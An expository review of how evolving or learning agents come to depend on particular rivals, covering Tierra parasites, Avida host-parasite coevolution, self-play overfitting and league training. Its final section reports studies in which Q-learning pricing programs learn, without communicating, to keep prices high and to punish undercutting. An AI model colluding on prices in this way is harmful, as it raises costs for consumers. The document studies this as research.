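These tests fill every cell of the four-cell design. The ancestor serves as S because it never evolved beside anything, and it reproduces both alone and among other ancestors. If reproducing counts as 1 and failing as 0, the parasite's acquired dependence is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1, the highest possible value. Tierra also shows how the dependence could arise through a single mutation, an explanation Dedeine and colleagues lacked for their wasp. Without a host in reach, that mutation would end the line at once, so the line could survive it only because hosts were present.

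Growing the parasite in an empty memory is a cleaner test than deleting its hosts. Tierra's deletion routine frees a dead program's memory but leaves the code there until something overwrites it, and Ray thought that parasites did not distinguish living code from dead. A parasite may therefore be able to keep using a dead host's copying routine, as long as the code is within reach.

Ray also created a dependence by hand, by cutting the ancestor into two overlapping programs of 46 and 64 instructions, each with code that the other lacked. Each could reproduce only when the other was present. He didn't know whether such pairs ever evolved without his help.

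A program can be short and still copy itself alone. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest self-copying program to evolve in Tierra had only 22 instructions, less than half the parasite's length, and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. A missing part does not prove dependence either. The ancestor used a label at its end to measure itself, but in one run Ray found programs without one. They located a label in their middle instead, subtracted to get half their length, and doubled it.

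### Hosts that resist and hosts that exploit

Some hosts evolved resistance. The parasite 0045aaa persisted indefinitely with the ancestor, but when Ray placed it between two copies of a 79-instruction program, 0079aab, it reproduced a little and soon disappeared. Programs of 79 instructions dominated long stretches of some runs, and parasites kept appearing among them without becoming established.

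A descendant of the parasite, 0051aao, later got past the resistance. It differs from 0045aaa by one event, in which seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one. It coexisted with 0079aab, whereas 14 other parasites of the same length failed to invade. Ray concluded that 0051aao had evolved "some way" round the immunity. He had the complete code of both programs, but he inferred that the host was resistant, and that 0051aao overcame this, from growing them together. These are replacement tests, in the first section's terms, and they show that the parasites differed in which hosts they could use.

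Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited parasites. One of them, 0080gai, differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs 0080gai's copying routine, the routine sends the parasite's processor into 0080gai's own code instead of back to the parasite. That code replaces the stored address and length with those of 0080gai, so the processor then makes copies of 0080gai. Ray found that hyper-parasites could also reproduce alone, so they gained from parasites without needing them.

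Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. These relatives then evolved a new dependence on one another. One 61-instruction program, 0061acg, could copy itself only in a group. To measure itself again after copying, it jumps to a label that lies at the end of a program instead of the start. This works only if a similar program sits just before it in memory, so that the jump lands at the end of that neighbour and the processor runs on into the start of 0061acg. Ray suggested that these programs benefited from being small. They were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because they used labels of three instructions instead of four. Cheaters then evolved, including the 27-instruction 0027aab, which sat between two members of a group and captured the processor as it passed.

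Later researchers made Ray's method of running programs together more systematic. Tierra recorded whether a program had accessed another program's code but not which program's, as *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009) explains, so researchers had to run programs in pairs to find out which depended on which. Standish, in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, classed each program in each pairing as infertile, reproducing once, reproducing the same offspring repeatedly, or reproducing without settling into a repeated pattern. He found 103 distinct patterns of behaviour among half of the 1,660 programs from a 24-hour run. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* describes a special simulator that ran such pairings nearly 1,000 times faster than Tierra.

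In his last ecological experiment, Ray tested how parasites affect a community of hosts. He started with hosts of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he restarted the same community with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. Ray reports one run of each kind, so the results are only suggestive, but they raise the question of whether hosts can come to need their parasites.

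### Host diversity in Avida

Charles Ofria and colleagues at Michigan State University studied that question in Avida, another system of self-copying programs. In these experiments, a host must perform at least one of nine logic functions, such as NOT or AND, to obtain the resource it needs to reproduce. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same functions. It then runs inside the host and takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time. The experimenters supplied the first parasites and designed them to need hosts. Any dependence of hosts on parasites would have to evolve, and it would not show up as a missing routine.

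Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Each lasted 200,000 updates, an update being the time in which the average program executes 30 instructions. They classified hosts by which of the nine functions they performed and measured diversity with the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

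where pᵢ is the share of hosts with the i-th combination of functions. H rises with the number of combinations and with how evenly the hosts are spread over them. Parasites raised it by 1.784 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.506 to 2.063). If all combinations were equally common, that would mean about six times as many of them.

In a second comparison, the researchers switched off mutation after 100,000 updates and let the populations settle for another 100,000. Hosts with parasites were still more diverse than those without, by 1.15 (0.933 to 1.434). This suggests that the parasites helped preserve existing variety as well as generate more. Both figures leave out nine of the 50 parasite communities, in which the parasites had died out with or without continuing mutation, so they may overstate the average effect of introducing parasites.

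The experiment stopped mutation but kept the parasites throughout, so it doesn't show whether hosts that had become diverse alongside parasites would have stayed diverse after the parasites were removed.

### Complex functions, and what happened after a cure

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) did remove them in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. They again ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, this time for 500,000 updates. Every run began with a host that could perform only NOT. They measured a function's complexity by the fewest NAND operations needed to perform it, since NAND is the only logic operation in Avida's language. NOT takes one, and EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal, takes five. The shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions working together. A host gained no more of the resource from EQU than from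 NOT.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The parasites tended to accumulate functions, often four or five each, so a host could rarely escape by going back to a function that its ancestors had abandoned. It had to evolve a new one, and the functions its ancestors had not used were mostly complex. In a further experiment that supported this explanation, Zaman and colleagues matched one host against one parasite at a time, which removed the benefit of retaining old functions. The hosts ended up no more complex than hosts that had evolved alone.

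In a third set of 50 runs, the researchers removed all the parasites at the halfway point. These runs used the same random seeds as the runs with parasites, so their first halves were identical. In two other treatments, the hosts faced parasites that could not respond to them. One used frozen parasites, which kept the mix of types recorded halfway through an earlier run, and the other used replayed parasites, which repeated the changes from an earlier run.

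The paper uses the Mann-Whitney U statistic to compare treatments. Dividing U by the number of possible pairs of runs, one from each treatment, gives the percentage of pairs in which the first treatment produced the more complex hosts, with ties counted as half. The approximate results are below.

| Parasites during the run | More complex than hosts that evolved alone | Less complex than hosts with coevolving parasites |
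|---|---|---|
| Coevolving throughout | 92% | – |
| Coevolving, then removed halfway | 68% | 78% |
| Frozen | 68% | 79% |
| Replayed | 62% | 77% |

Zaman and colleagues concluded that complexity depended on parasites that could respond to their hosts. The frozen treatment comes close to the sham control described earlier. The replayed treatment is weaker evidence because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of those runs, including 12 in which the parasites had also died out originally. Many hosts therefore spent part of the run without parasites, which alone could have lowered their complexity.

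The cured hosts kept some of the complexity they had gained, but they ended well below the hosts that still had parasites. Some of this gap may be growth they missed in the second half, rather than loss. But most of the complexity had already evolved by the halfway point, and another experiment showed that complexity declines without parasites. In that experiment, Zaman and colleagues started new populations with hosts that could perform only EQU. Complexity fell both with and without parasites, but it levelled off higher with them, and each condition settled at about the same level as when the hosts had begun with NOT.

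Coevolution also made it easier for hosts to switch functions. For the most common host in each final population, the researchers tested every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The researchers didn't report this test for the cured hosts, so it is unknown whether the flexibility lasts after the parasites are gone.

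The experiments answer the question about learning better than the other two questions about need. Under these conditions, hosts needed parasites to evolve EQU within the time allowed. But in an earlier Avida study by Lenski and colleagues, which gave larger rewards for more complex functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU without parasites, so hosts don't need them under all conditions. The cured runs answer the question about decay over about 4,000 generations, at the first host's rate of reproduction.

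Neither Avida paper tests whether a finished host needs its parasites to function, which would take a four-cell test with mutation switched off. Under Avida's rules, the coevolved hosts would probably do better without parasites, because their logic functions would still earn them the resource and they would keep the 80 per cent of processor time that a parasite takes.

### Defences that cost something

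Defences against parasites can also fade once they have worked. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied Stringmol, a system in which programs copy other programs that attach to them. A parasite is a program that gets copied but can't copy in return. Twelve of their 20 runs ended in extinction. In one of the surviving runs, the copiers evolved a series of checks that a partner had to pass, and parasites fell to 323 of 5,671 reactions. With parasites so rare, selection favoured efficiency again, and the copiers lost these defences. New parasites then arose.

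Acquired dependence can also take the form of a missed gain, when a host keeps up a defence after its parasite is gone. Seoane and Solé (2019), in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, modelled hosts that earn rewards by predicting a string of bits, and parasites that take a share by predicting their hosts. A host can become harder to predict by randomly flipping some of its own guesses, but it then makes more mistakes. When the parasite's share was in a middle range, the best amount of flipping was enough to kill the parasite but left the host with less than a parasite-free host could earn without flipping. If the parasite were removed beforehand, a host that kept flipping would gain nothing, while a host that never flipped would recover its full reward.

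### What code can reveal that a network's weights cannot

The code of the Tierra parasite 0045aaa shows that it lacks a copying routine. A trained neural network is harder to read this way because it stores its behaviour as numerical weights, with no labelled section for copying, searching or following a rival. The contrast is weaker for the other programs in this section, because researchers did not rely on code alone. Ray grew programs together to establish the immunity of 0079aab. Hickinbotham and colleagues had every instruction of their programs, but to classify one as a parasite they still had to work out what would happen if the two partners swapped roles.

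Code that evolved against a competitor can look pointless when read without it. Some copiers evolved a loop in which a program overwrote itself with its own code before copying its partner. The loop produced nothing new, slowed every copy and roughly doubled the mutation rate. But it also imposed a delay that the parasites couldn't avoid, and they had been winning because they were short and quick to copy.

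A network can depend on its rival without lacking any ability. The invented robot that follows its rival can steer, see and collect items, but it learned to steer by the rival's position. Removing components from a network can help locate such a habit, but the basic test is still to remove the rival, in a test like Ray's. The result may be harder to interpret than in Tierra, where the parasite either reproduces or doesn't, because a network keeps producing actions without its rival and may do only somewhat worse.

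A network that has learned to rely on a rival is also harder to repair than 0045aaa. Correcting one bit and restoring the 35 missing instructions turns 0045aaa back into its self-copying ancestor. For the network, there is usually no such list of missing parts, and the practical remedy is more training without the rival.

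## Self-play agents that do well only against their training partner

A neural network trained by self-play may play much worse against an unfamiliar opponent, and the scores from its training games don't show this. This problem, called competitive overfitting, is harder to notice than a Tierra parasite's dependence on its host, because the parasite stops reproducing without a host, while the network keeps playing. In one reported case, an agent's win rate against a random player fell from 73.5 per cent to 21.6 per cent, while it and its training partner continued to beat each other about equally often.

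### How two learners drift together

A learning agent gets feedback only about situations that come up in its games, and in self-play those depend partly on its partner's habits. Suppose two agents are fighting over territory on a grid and both happen to head for the centre early on. The first learns to cut the second off there. The second learns a way round, and the first learns to guard it. After thousands of games, both may be expert in this one fight but have hardly ever met an opponent that wanders along the edge, so they have had little reward for learning to deal with one. A neural network also uses the same weights in every situation, so updates that improve its play in the centre can worsen its play at the edge.

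Self-play can confine agents to a narrow range of peaceful play. Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1998), in *Animal-Animat Coevolution*, studied Tron, a game in which two players leave walls behind them as they move and the first to hit a wall loses. Programs that evolved by playing each other often settled into what the researchers called "live and let live", with each winding itself into a tight spiral as far from the other as possible. Players that never approach each other get no practice at attacking or at surviving an attack.

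Learners can also cycle through the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, two learners can keep switching to whatever beats the other's latest strategy. Each switch looks like an improvement, but after three switches a learner is back to its original strategy.

None of this needs to show in the win rate between the two, since both can get worse together. The formula behind the Elo system, which rates chess players, makes this explicit:

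P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

How often each learner beats the other depends only on the difference between their ratings, r₁ and r₂. If two equally rated learners both become 300 points weaker against everyone else, they still beat each other half the time.

### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports such a decline in a small game. Two agents, Pink and Green, move at the same time on a 10 by 10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. Instead of moving, an agent can lock its current tile so that the other can never reclaim it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. In 1,000 games between two random players, each side won about half, so neither starting position has an advantage.

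Singh trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The first version had five errors. One error gave an agent a bonus at every step for all the tiles it had locked so far, which outweighed every other reward. After correcting the errors, Singh trained a new pair and tested Pink against a player that chose its moves at random.

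| Training | Episodes | Wins against a random player | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with the five errors | 84,000 | 26.8% | 1 |
| Self-play, errors corrected | 8,000 | 73.5% | 1 |
| The same run, continued | 12,000 | 21.6% | 1 |
| Random opponent in 20% of episodes | 12,000 | 77.1% (mean) | 10 |

Between episodes 8,000 and 12,000, Pink's win rate against Green over the latest 100 games stayed near 50 per cent, so the win rate alone did not reveal a problem.

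The remedy in the last row, which Singh calls opponent mixing, is a single condition in the training program. In each episode, with probability 0.2, Green's moves come from a random player instead of Green's policy. Results from the ten runs ranged from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points.

The final 21.6 per cent is well below what a random player would score in Pink's place. Pink may have learned a harmful strategy, or it may have got stuck in unfamiliar positions, for example by walking into a wall over and over. An agent stuck like this would lose most games to a player that wanders about painting tiles. Singh published no analysis of the moves, so it is unclear what Pink was doing.

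It is also unclear whether Pink had specialised against Green, as Singh believes, or whether both agents had got worse, since the win rate between them would be near 50 per cent either way. Freezing Green at episode 8,000 and training Pink for another 4,000 episodes would help, like the sham control described earlier. If Pink collapsed against a partner that couldn't change, mutual adaptation would not be the cause.

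### How far one run can carry the claim

The collapse happened in one run, and Singh compares it with ten runs of the remedy. The paper reports a significance test of the difference (p < 10⁻⁷), but the test treats 21.6 per cent as an exact figure for pure self-play, so it accounts only for variation between runs of the remedy. At the 35 episodes a minute that Singh reports, repeating pure self-play for 12,000 episodes would take under six hours.

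The test of the remedy, opponent mixing, is also easier than it seems, because it uses the same random player that the agents met in about 2,400 of their 12,000 training episodes. Their win rate of 77.1 per cent shows that they learned to beat an opponent they had practised against. How they would do against a third kind of player is unknown.

Singh also removed the other corrections one at a time, using a single seed for each. The agent still beat the random player 87.1 per cent of the time without the terminal reward, a bonus for winning, but only 9.6 per cent of the time without the method for crediting early moves.

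The third experiment, which left Pink's inputs unscaled, is harder to explain. Pink won only 12.6 per cent of its test games, even though a fifth of its training games were supposed to be against the random player. Singh attributes this to faster overfitting, because by episode 8,400 Pink was winning 97 to 100 per cent of its latest 100 training games. But if those games included the usual 20 or so against the random player, Pink must have won nearly all of them. Either Pink later lost the ability to beat that player, or testing differed from training in some way.

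According to Singh, the collapsed pair had reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Singh did not test this, and the paper's own figures contradict it if the goal is to win games. Green was winning about half its games against Pink. A random player in Green's place would have won about 78 per cent, or slightly less allowing for draws, so Green could have won many more games by moving at random. The pair might still have been in equilibrium for the rewards used in training, which included bonuses for painting and locking tiles.

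There is a standard way to check such claims. For each player, hold the others fixed, find the best possible reply to them, and record how much the player would gain by switching to it. The sum of these gains is called NashConv:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [max over σ′ᵢ of uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

It is zero at an equilibrium. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, it is at least about 0.28 for the collapsed pair, based on Green's available gain alone.

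Singh's test replaces Green with a random player rather than removing it. To test removal, Singh would have to take Green off the board or make it do nothing, as other researchers have done with simulated fighters, and count the tiles Pink holds at the end.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

Cross-play can test for overfitting without the need to choose an outside opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a measure called joint-policy correlation. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produced a player 1 and a player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and recorded each pair's average total reward over 100 episodes.

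Here is an invented example with three runs:

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Player 1 from run B | 21 | 33 | 15 |
| Player 1 from run C | 15 | 9 | 27 |

Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, with a mean D of (30 + 33 + 27)/3 = 30. The other six cells hold pairs of strangers, with a mean O of (18 + 12 + 21 + 15 + 15 + 9)/6 = 15. The proportional loss is

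R = (D − O)/D = (30 − 15)/30 = 0.5,

so these agents lose half their reward when they play with a stranger trained in exactly the same way.

Lanctot and colleagues used three games in which agents see only part of a grid. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam, which sends the opponent back to a starting point. In gathering, the agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents score when both have reached their destinations. The table compares agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment, with agents that trained against a mixture of policies.

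| Game and map | Independent learners, own partner | Independent learners, stranger | Loss | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0% | 1% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | −1% |

The paper gives losses of 62.5 and 8.2 per cent for small3, but these don't follow from its averages, so the table uses the averages.

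From small2 to small4, the laser tag maps get larger, the agents see a smaller part of each, and their losses from changing partners grow. An agent that can't see its partner has to rely more on where it expects the partner to be, and a new partner may be somewhere else. In gathering and pathfind, agents hardly need to respond to each other, which is presumably why changing partners made little difference.

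The mixture came from a method the paper calls deep cognitive hierarchies. Its agents learn in levels, starting from random play, and each agent trains against a mix of policies from its own level and the levels below. On small2, ten levels of this lowered the reward with a familiar partner from 30.44 to 28.20 and raised the reward with a stranger from 20.03 to 26.63. Five levels gave most of the benefit on small4, where the loss was 25 per cent with three levels, 16 per cent with five and 15 per cent with ten.

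Laser tag is only partly competitive, because agents lose no points when they are tagged. Two agents that stay where they can keep tagging each other both score well. The losses may therefore reflect broken coordination as much as lost fighting skill.

The measure works in laser tag but would fail in Territory Paint Wars, where one side's win is the other's loss. Every pair's total is then the same, so D and O are equal. Lanctot and colleagues describe a version with a separate matrix for each player, but this too would miss a collapse like Singh's. If several runs had all collapsed, each Pink that had lost its general skill would meet Greens that had lost theirs, and the average win rate between agents from different runs would stay near 50 per cent. Detecting the decline would require an opponent from outside those runs.

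### Cross-play in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use matrices of this kind. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies nearly the same calculation to each pair of runs separately:

s(i, j) = [J(i, j) + J(j, i)] / [J(i, i) + J(j, j)],

where J(i, j) is the reward when player 1 comes from run i and player 2 from run j. In the invented matrix, runs A and B get (18 + 21)/(30 + 33) = 0.62, A and C get 0.47, and B and C get 0.40. The scores show which runs learned compatible habits, and the paper uses them to sort training partners into clusters.

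A low cross-play score has at least two possible causes. The agents may have learned different conventions, or a stranger may lead them into situations they have never practised. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the two. Ten agents train only by self-play, but their episodes start from situations that arose when agents from different runs played together. The agents practise the unfamiliar situations but have no chance to agree on conventions with a stranger. If the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closes, unfamiliar situations were the cause.

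Agents that differ only in their random seed may also be too similar to test how well an agent plays with unfamiliar partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) therefore distinguishes cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm from cross-play between agents trained with different algorithms. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) keeps the algorithm fixed and varies implementation details, such as the type of network, with eight seeds for each variant.

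Some recent self-play agents also do well with partners they didn't train with. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers trained by self-play from five seeds had about the same success rates and drove about as realistically with agents from other seeds as with their own. Because driving isn't a contest, this is better evidence about shared conventions than about overfitting to a rival.

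Results from competitive games are more mixed. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested TactiCrafter, a system of language-model agents that plays team contests in Minecraft. TactiCrafter played 20 consecutive episodes against an identical copy of itself, and every five episodes the researchers tested it against the benchmark's built-in opponents. It overfitted to its own strategies and did worse against different ones. In the Mushroom War scenario, where the opponent has little effect on a team's own objectives, self-play could still improve its results against the built-in opponents. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar contrast between laser tag and gathering.

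*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a game strategy, and tested the strategies against five opponents used in training and five held back. The system with the smallest performance gap between the two groups, FAMOU running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, won over 70 per cent of its games against eight of the ten opponents. Another, OpenEvolve running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, won under 30 per cent against many of the held-back opponents. It also did relatively poorly against the training opponents, so part of the problem was that its strategies were weak in general.

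*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a self-play agent that did well against both earlier versions of itself and people. The final policy won or drew more than half its games against every version stored during training. Four people also played five games each against it in a sumo contest between four-legged robots, and won two of the twenty. The games against stored versions show that the policy had not lost the ability to beat them, but those versions came from the same run and may share its weaknesses. The games against people are a better test for such weaknesses, though twenty is a small number.

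### Tron players against people

The Tron project, which began in 1997, also used people as outside opponents. Funes and colleagues put the game on the internet, where visitors played against evolved programs called robots. Each robot sensed the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions and used a short evolved formula to decide when to turn.

One population of 100 robots played the visitors. After each generation, ten new robots replaced the ten that had done worst against people. The new robots were bred on a separate server by playing other robots. Their training opponents there included the 15 robots with the best results against people, so the games against people influenced the new robots indirectly. Over the first 37,295 games, the robots' win rate rose from about 28 to about 55 per cent. Different people played at different times and also improved with practice, so the rise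 doesn't measure the robots' progress alone.

In *Evolving Agents Without Human Intervention*, Funes describes a control experiment to test whether human opponents had been necessary. The set-up was similar, but the robots evolved only against each other, for 600 generations. Funes then picked ten robots, each the best of its generation, and entered them in the population that played people. *Test Against Humans* reports each robot's score against a fixed set of test opponents and its percentile based on games with people.

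| Generation | Wins against the fixed test set | Share of ranked robots that did worse against people |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 387 | 46.7% | 80.6% |
| 401 | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| 354 | 61.1% | 80.0% |
| 541 | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| 462 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 570 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 416 | 75.6% | 40.7% |
| 410 | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| 535 | 96.7% | 77.2% |

The robot that did worst on the test set was also by far the worst against people. Among the other nine, test results did not predict results against people. The robot from generation 387 lost more than half its test games, yet it did slightly better against people than the robot from generation 535, which won nearly all its test games. The rank correlation between test results and results against people is about 0.18 for all ten robots and about −0.13 without the worst one.

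Each of these robots was the champion of its generation, so success within the population didn't indicate which of them would do well against people. Later champions weren't reliably better than earlier ones. Funes concluded that after about 100 generations the population was moving from one strategy to another without improving overall.

Ten robots are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and Funes chose them for their varied test scores. The table is still relevant to Singh's advice to test self-play agents regularly against a fixed outside opponent. Such a test can catch a complete failure like generation 360's, but it may not show how competent agents would rank against the opponents they will eventually meet.

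### Training against more than one opponent

All the remedies widen the range of opponents an agent meets in training. Singh's random player takes the least compute, followed by the pool of past opponents mentioned earlier.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) compared ways of drawing opponents from such a pool, using simulated bodies that try to push each other out of a sumo ring or knock each other down. They drew each opponent at random from the versions between δv and v, where v is the number of the opponent's latest version. With δ = 1 the agent always faces the latest version, and with δ = 0 it may face a version from any point in training. They trained agents with four values of δ and had them fight each other. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three.

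| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid body | Four-legged body |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| The latest fifth of versions (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| The latest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| All versions (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate with both bodies, but the best choice of opponents depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained four-legged robot is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it.

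Old versions of an agent from one training run share a history, so they may all have the same weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for very long did badly against opponents trained from other random seeds. They then trained three policies together, drawing each policy's opponents from current and past versions of all three. With the humanoid body, the best policy from this group clearly beat the best of three policies trained separately. With the four-legged body there was little difference, perhaps because separate runs already produced similar behaviour.

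Training against a fixed opponent doesn't solve the problem. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models on strategic games, compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. The models trained against the expert overfitted to it and generalised worse than those trained by self-play. Self-play provides at least some variety because the partner changes during training.

League training, the most elaborate remedy, adds agents whose job is to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind developed it for AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The league has three kinds of agent, and it regularly adds frozen copies of all of them to its pool of opponents:

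- Main agents are the ones meant to play well in the end. They play 35 per cent of their training games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past members of the league. The remaining 15 per cent go to old main agents they can no longer beat and to past exploiters, or to more self-play if there are none.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents to find flaws in them.
- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

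Choosing past opponents uniformly wastes many games on opponents that an agent always beats. AlphaStar instead chose opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is A's chance of beating B and p controls how strongly it favours hard opponents. If A beats three old opponents 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time and p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so A plays them in about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of these games.

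To see which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing the same race. They rated the agents by Elo against a fixed set of test agents. They also tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, as a sign of forgetting.

Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by an even mix of self-play and games against hard past opponents. The benefit of the mix showed mainly in the lowest win rate against past versions, which averaged 71 per cent for the mix and 46 per cent for plain self-play. Two methods that used only past opponents got much lower ratings, 1,273 and 1,143, so past opponents worked best when combined with self-play. Adding main exploiters to the mix raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

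Some of that last gain may come from the choice of test agents, which included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league. These probably resembled the exploiters that only the complete version had trained with. However, Vinyals and colleagues also tested the full league's main agents against a held-back set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and the main agents' results improved as training went on.

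Circular relationships, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are common in this game. Among the full league's agents for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 such cycles that included at least one exploiter, with each agent beating the next at least 70 per cent of the time. Only around 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents.

The finished agents rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so the rating doesn't measure how well they would do against someone who played the same agent repeatedly and looked for a weakness. Human data also contributed to their strength, alongside the league. Every agent in the league began by imitating human games, and in the smaller experiments an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149.

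A league can also lack variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller reconstruction of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters. Its agents kept improving, but the range of strategies in the league stayed severely limited. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* aims to improve the search for weaknesses by giving each exploiter a specific goal. Researchers have since applied the idea of accumulating opponents to code. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes programs that compete to survive in shared computer memory, and each new program must face all previous champions.

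## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high only with a familiar rival

In Territory Paint Wars, one agent's win was the other's loss, but rival sellers can both gain by keeping prices above the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that two pricing programs learned to do this without communicating. When the researchers paired programs from different runs, most of the extra profit disappeared and returned only after a long period of further learning.

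### Learning to charge more

The simulated market has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In each period, the sellers simultaneously choose from 15 prices, and a demand formula determines how much each sells. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of every action in every situation and corrects one entry after each action. The situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, the program makes the update

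Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [π + δ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the new situation, α sets the speed of learning, and δ = 0.95 is the weight on future profit. At first the program picks prices at random. Random choices become rarer as training goes on, and the program increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues ended a run when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

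They measured the outcome with an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.223 a period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so a profit of 0.320 gives an index of 0.097/0.114, or 0.85, which was the average over 1,000 runs in the main experiment. Other learning settings gave averages between 0.70 and 0.90.

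The gain was much smaller, at 0.16, when future profits counted for little (δ = 0.35). A gain of up to 0.12 can arise simply because the 15 available prices don't include the exact competitive price.

### Forcing one program to undercut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each settled pair to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program then cut its own price. Over the next five to seven periods, both usually returned to their earlier prices. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

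This looks like the retaliation that made TIT FOR TAT hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperation. We might expect a program with a general rule like this to use it on any rival.

### Testing the programs with a rival from another run

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) used nearly the same market, with 20 prices and eight cost levels, and trained 250 pairs of programs at each level. They then tested programs from one run against opponents from another, starting them at random prices with learning switched off. In the simplest version, the two runs differed only in their random seeds.

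The programs had an average profit gain of between 0.70 and 0.87 with their training rivals, depending on the cost level, but earned about the competitive profit on average with strangers. Letting the frozen programs play for longer did not raise their profits. When the new rival also had a different cost from the old one, profit gain fell by 72 per cent on average, calculated with the proportional-loss formula that Lanctot and colleagues used in cross-play.

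Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. Two pairs of programs that had settled on the same high price could respond differently to a price cut, because each pair had learned its own way of returning to that price. When a program from one pair was matched with a program from the other, the two could reach several different outcomes, and in their examples none of these was the high price that both had charged before.

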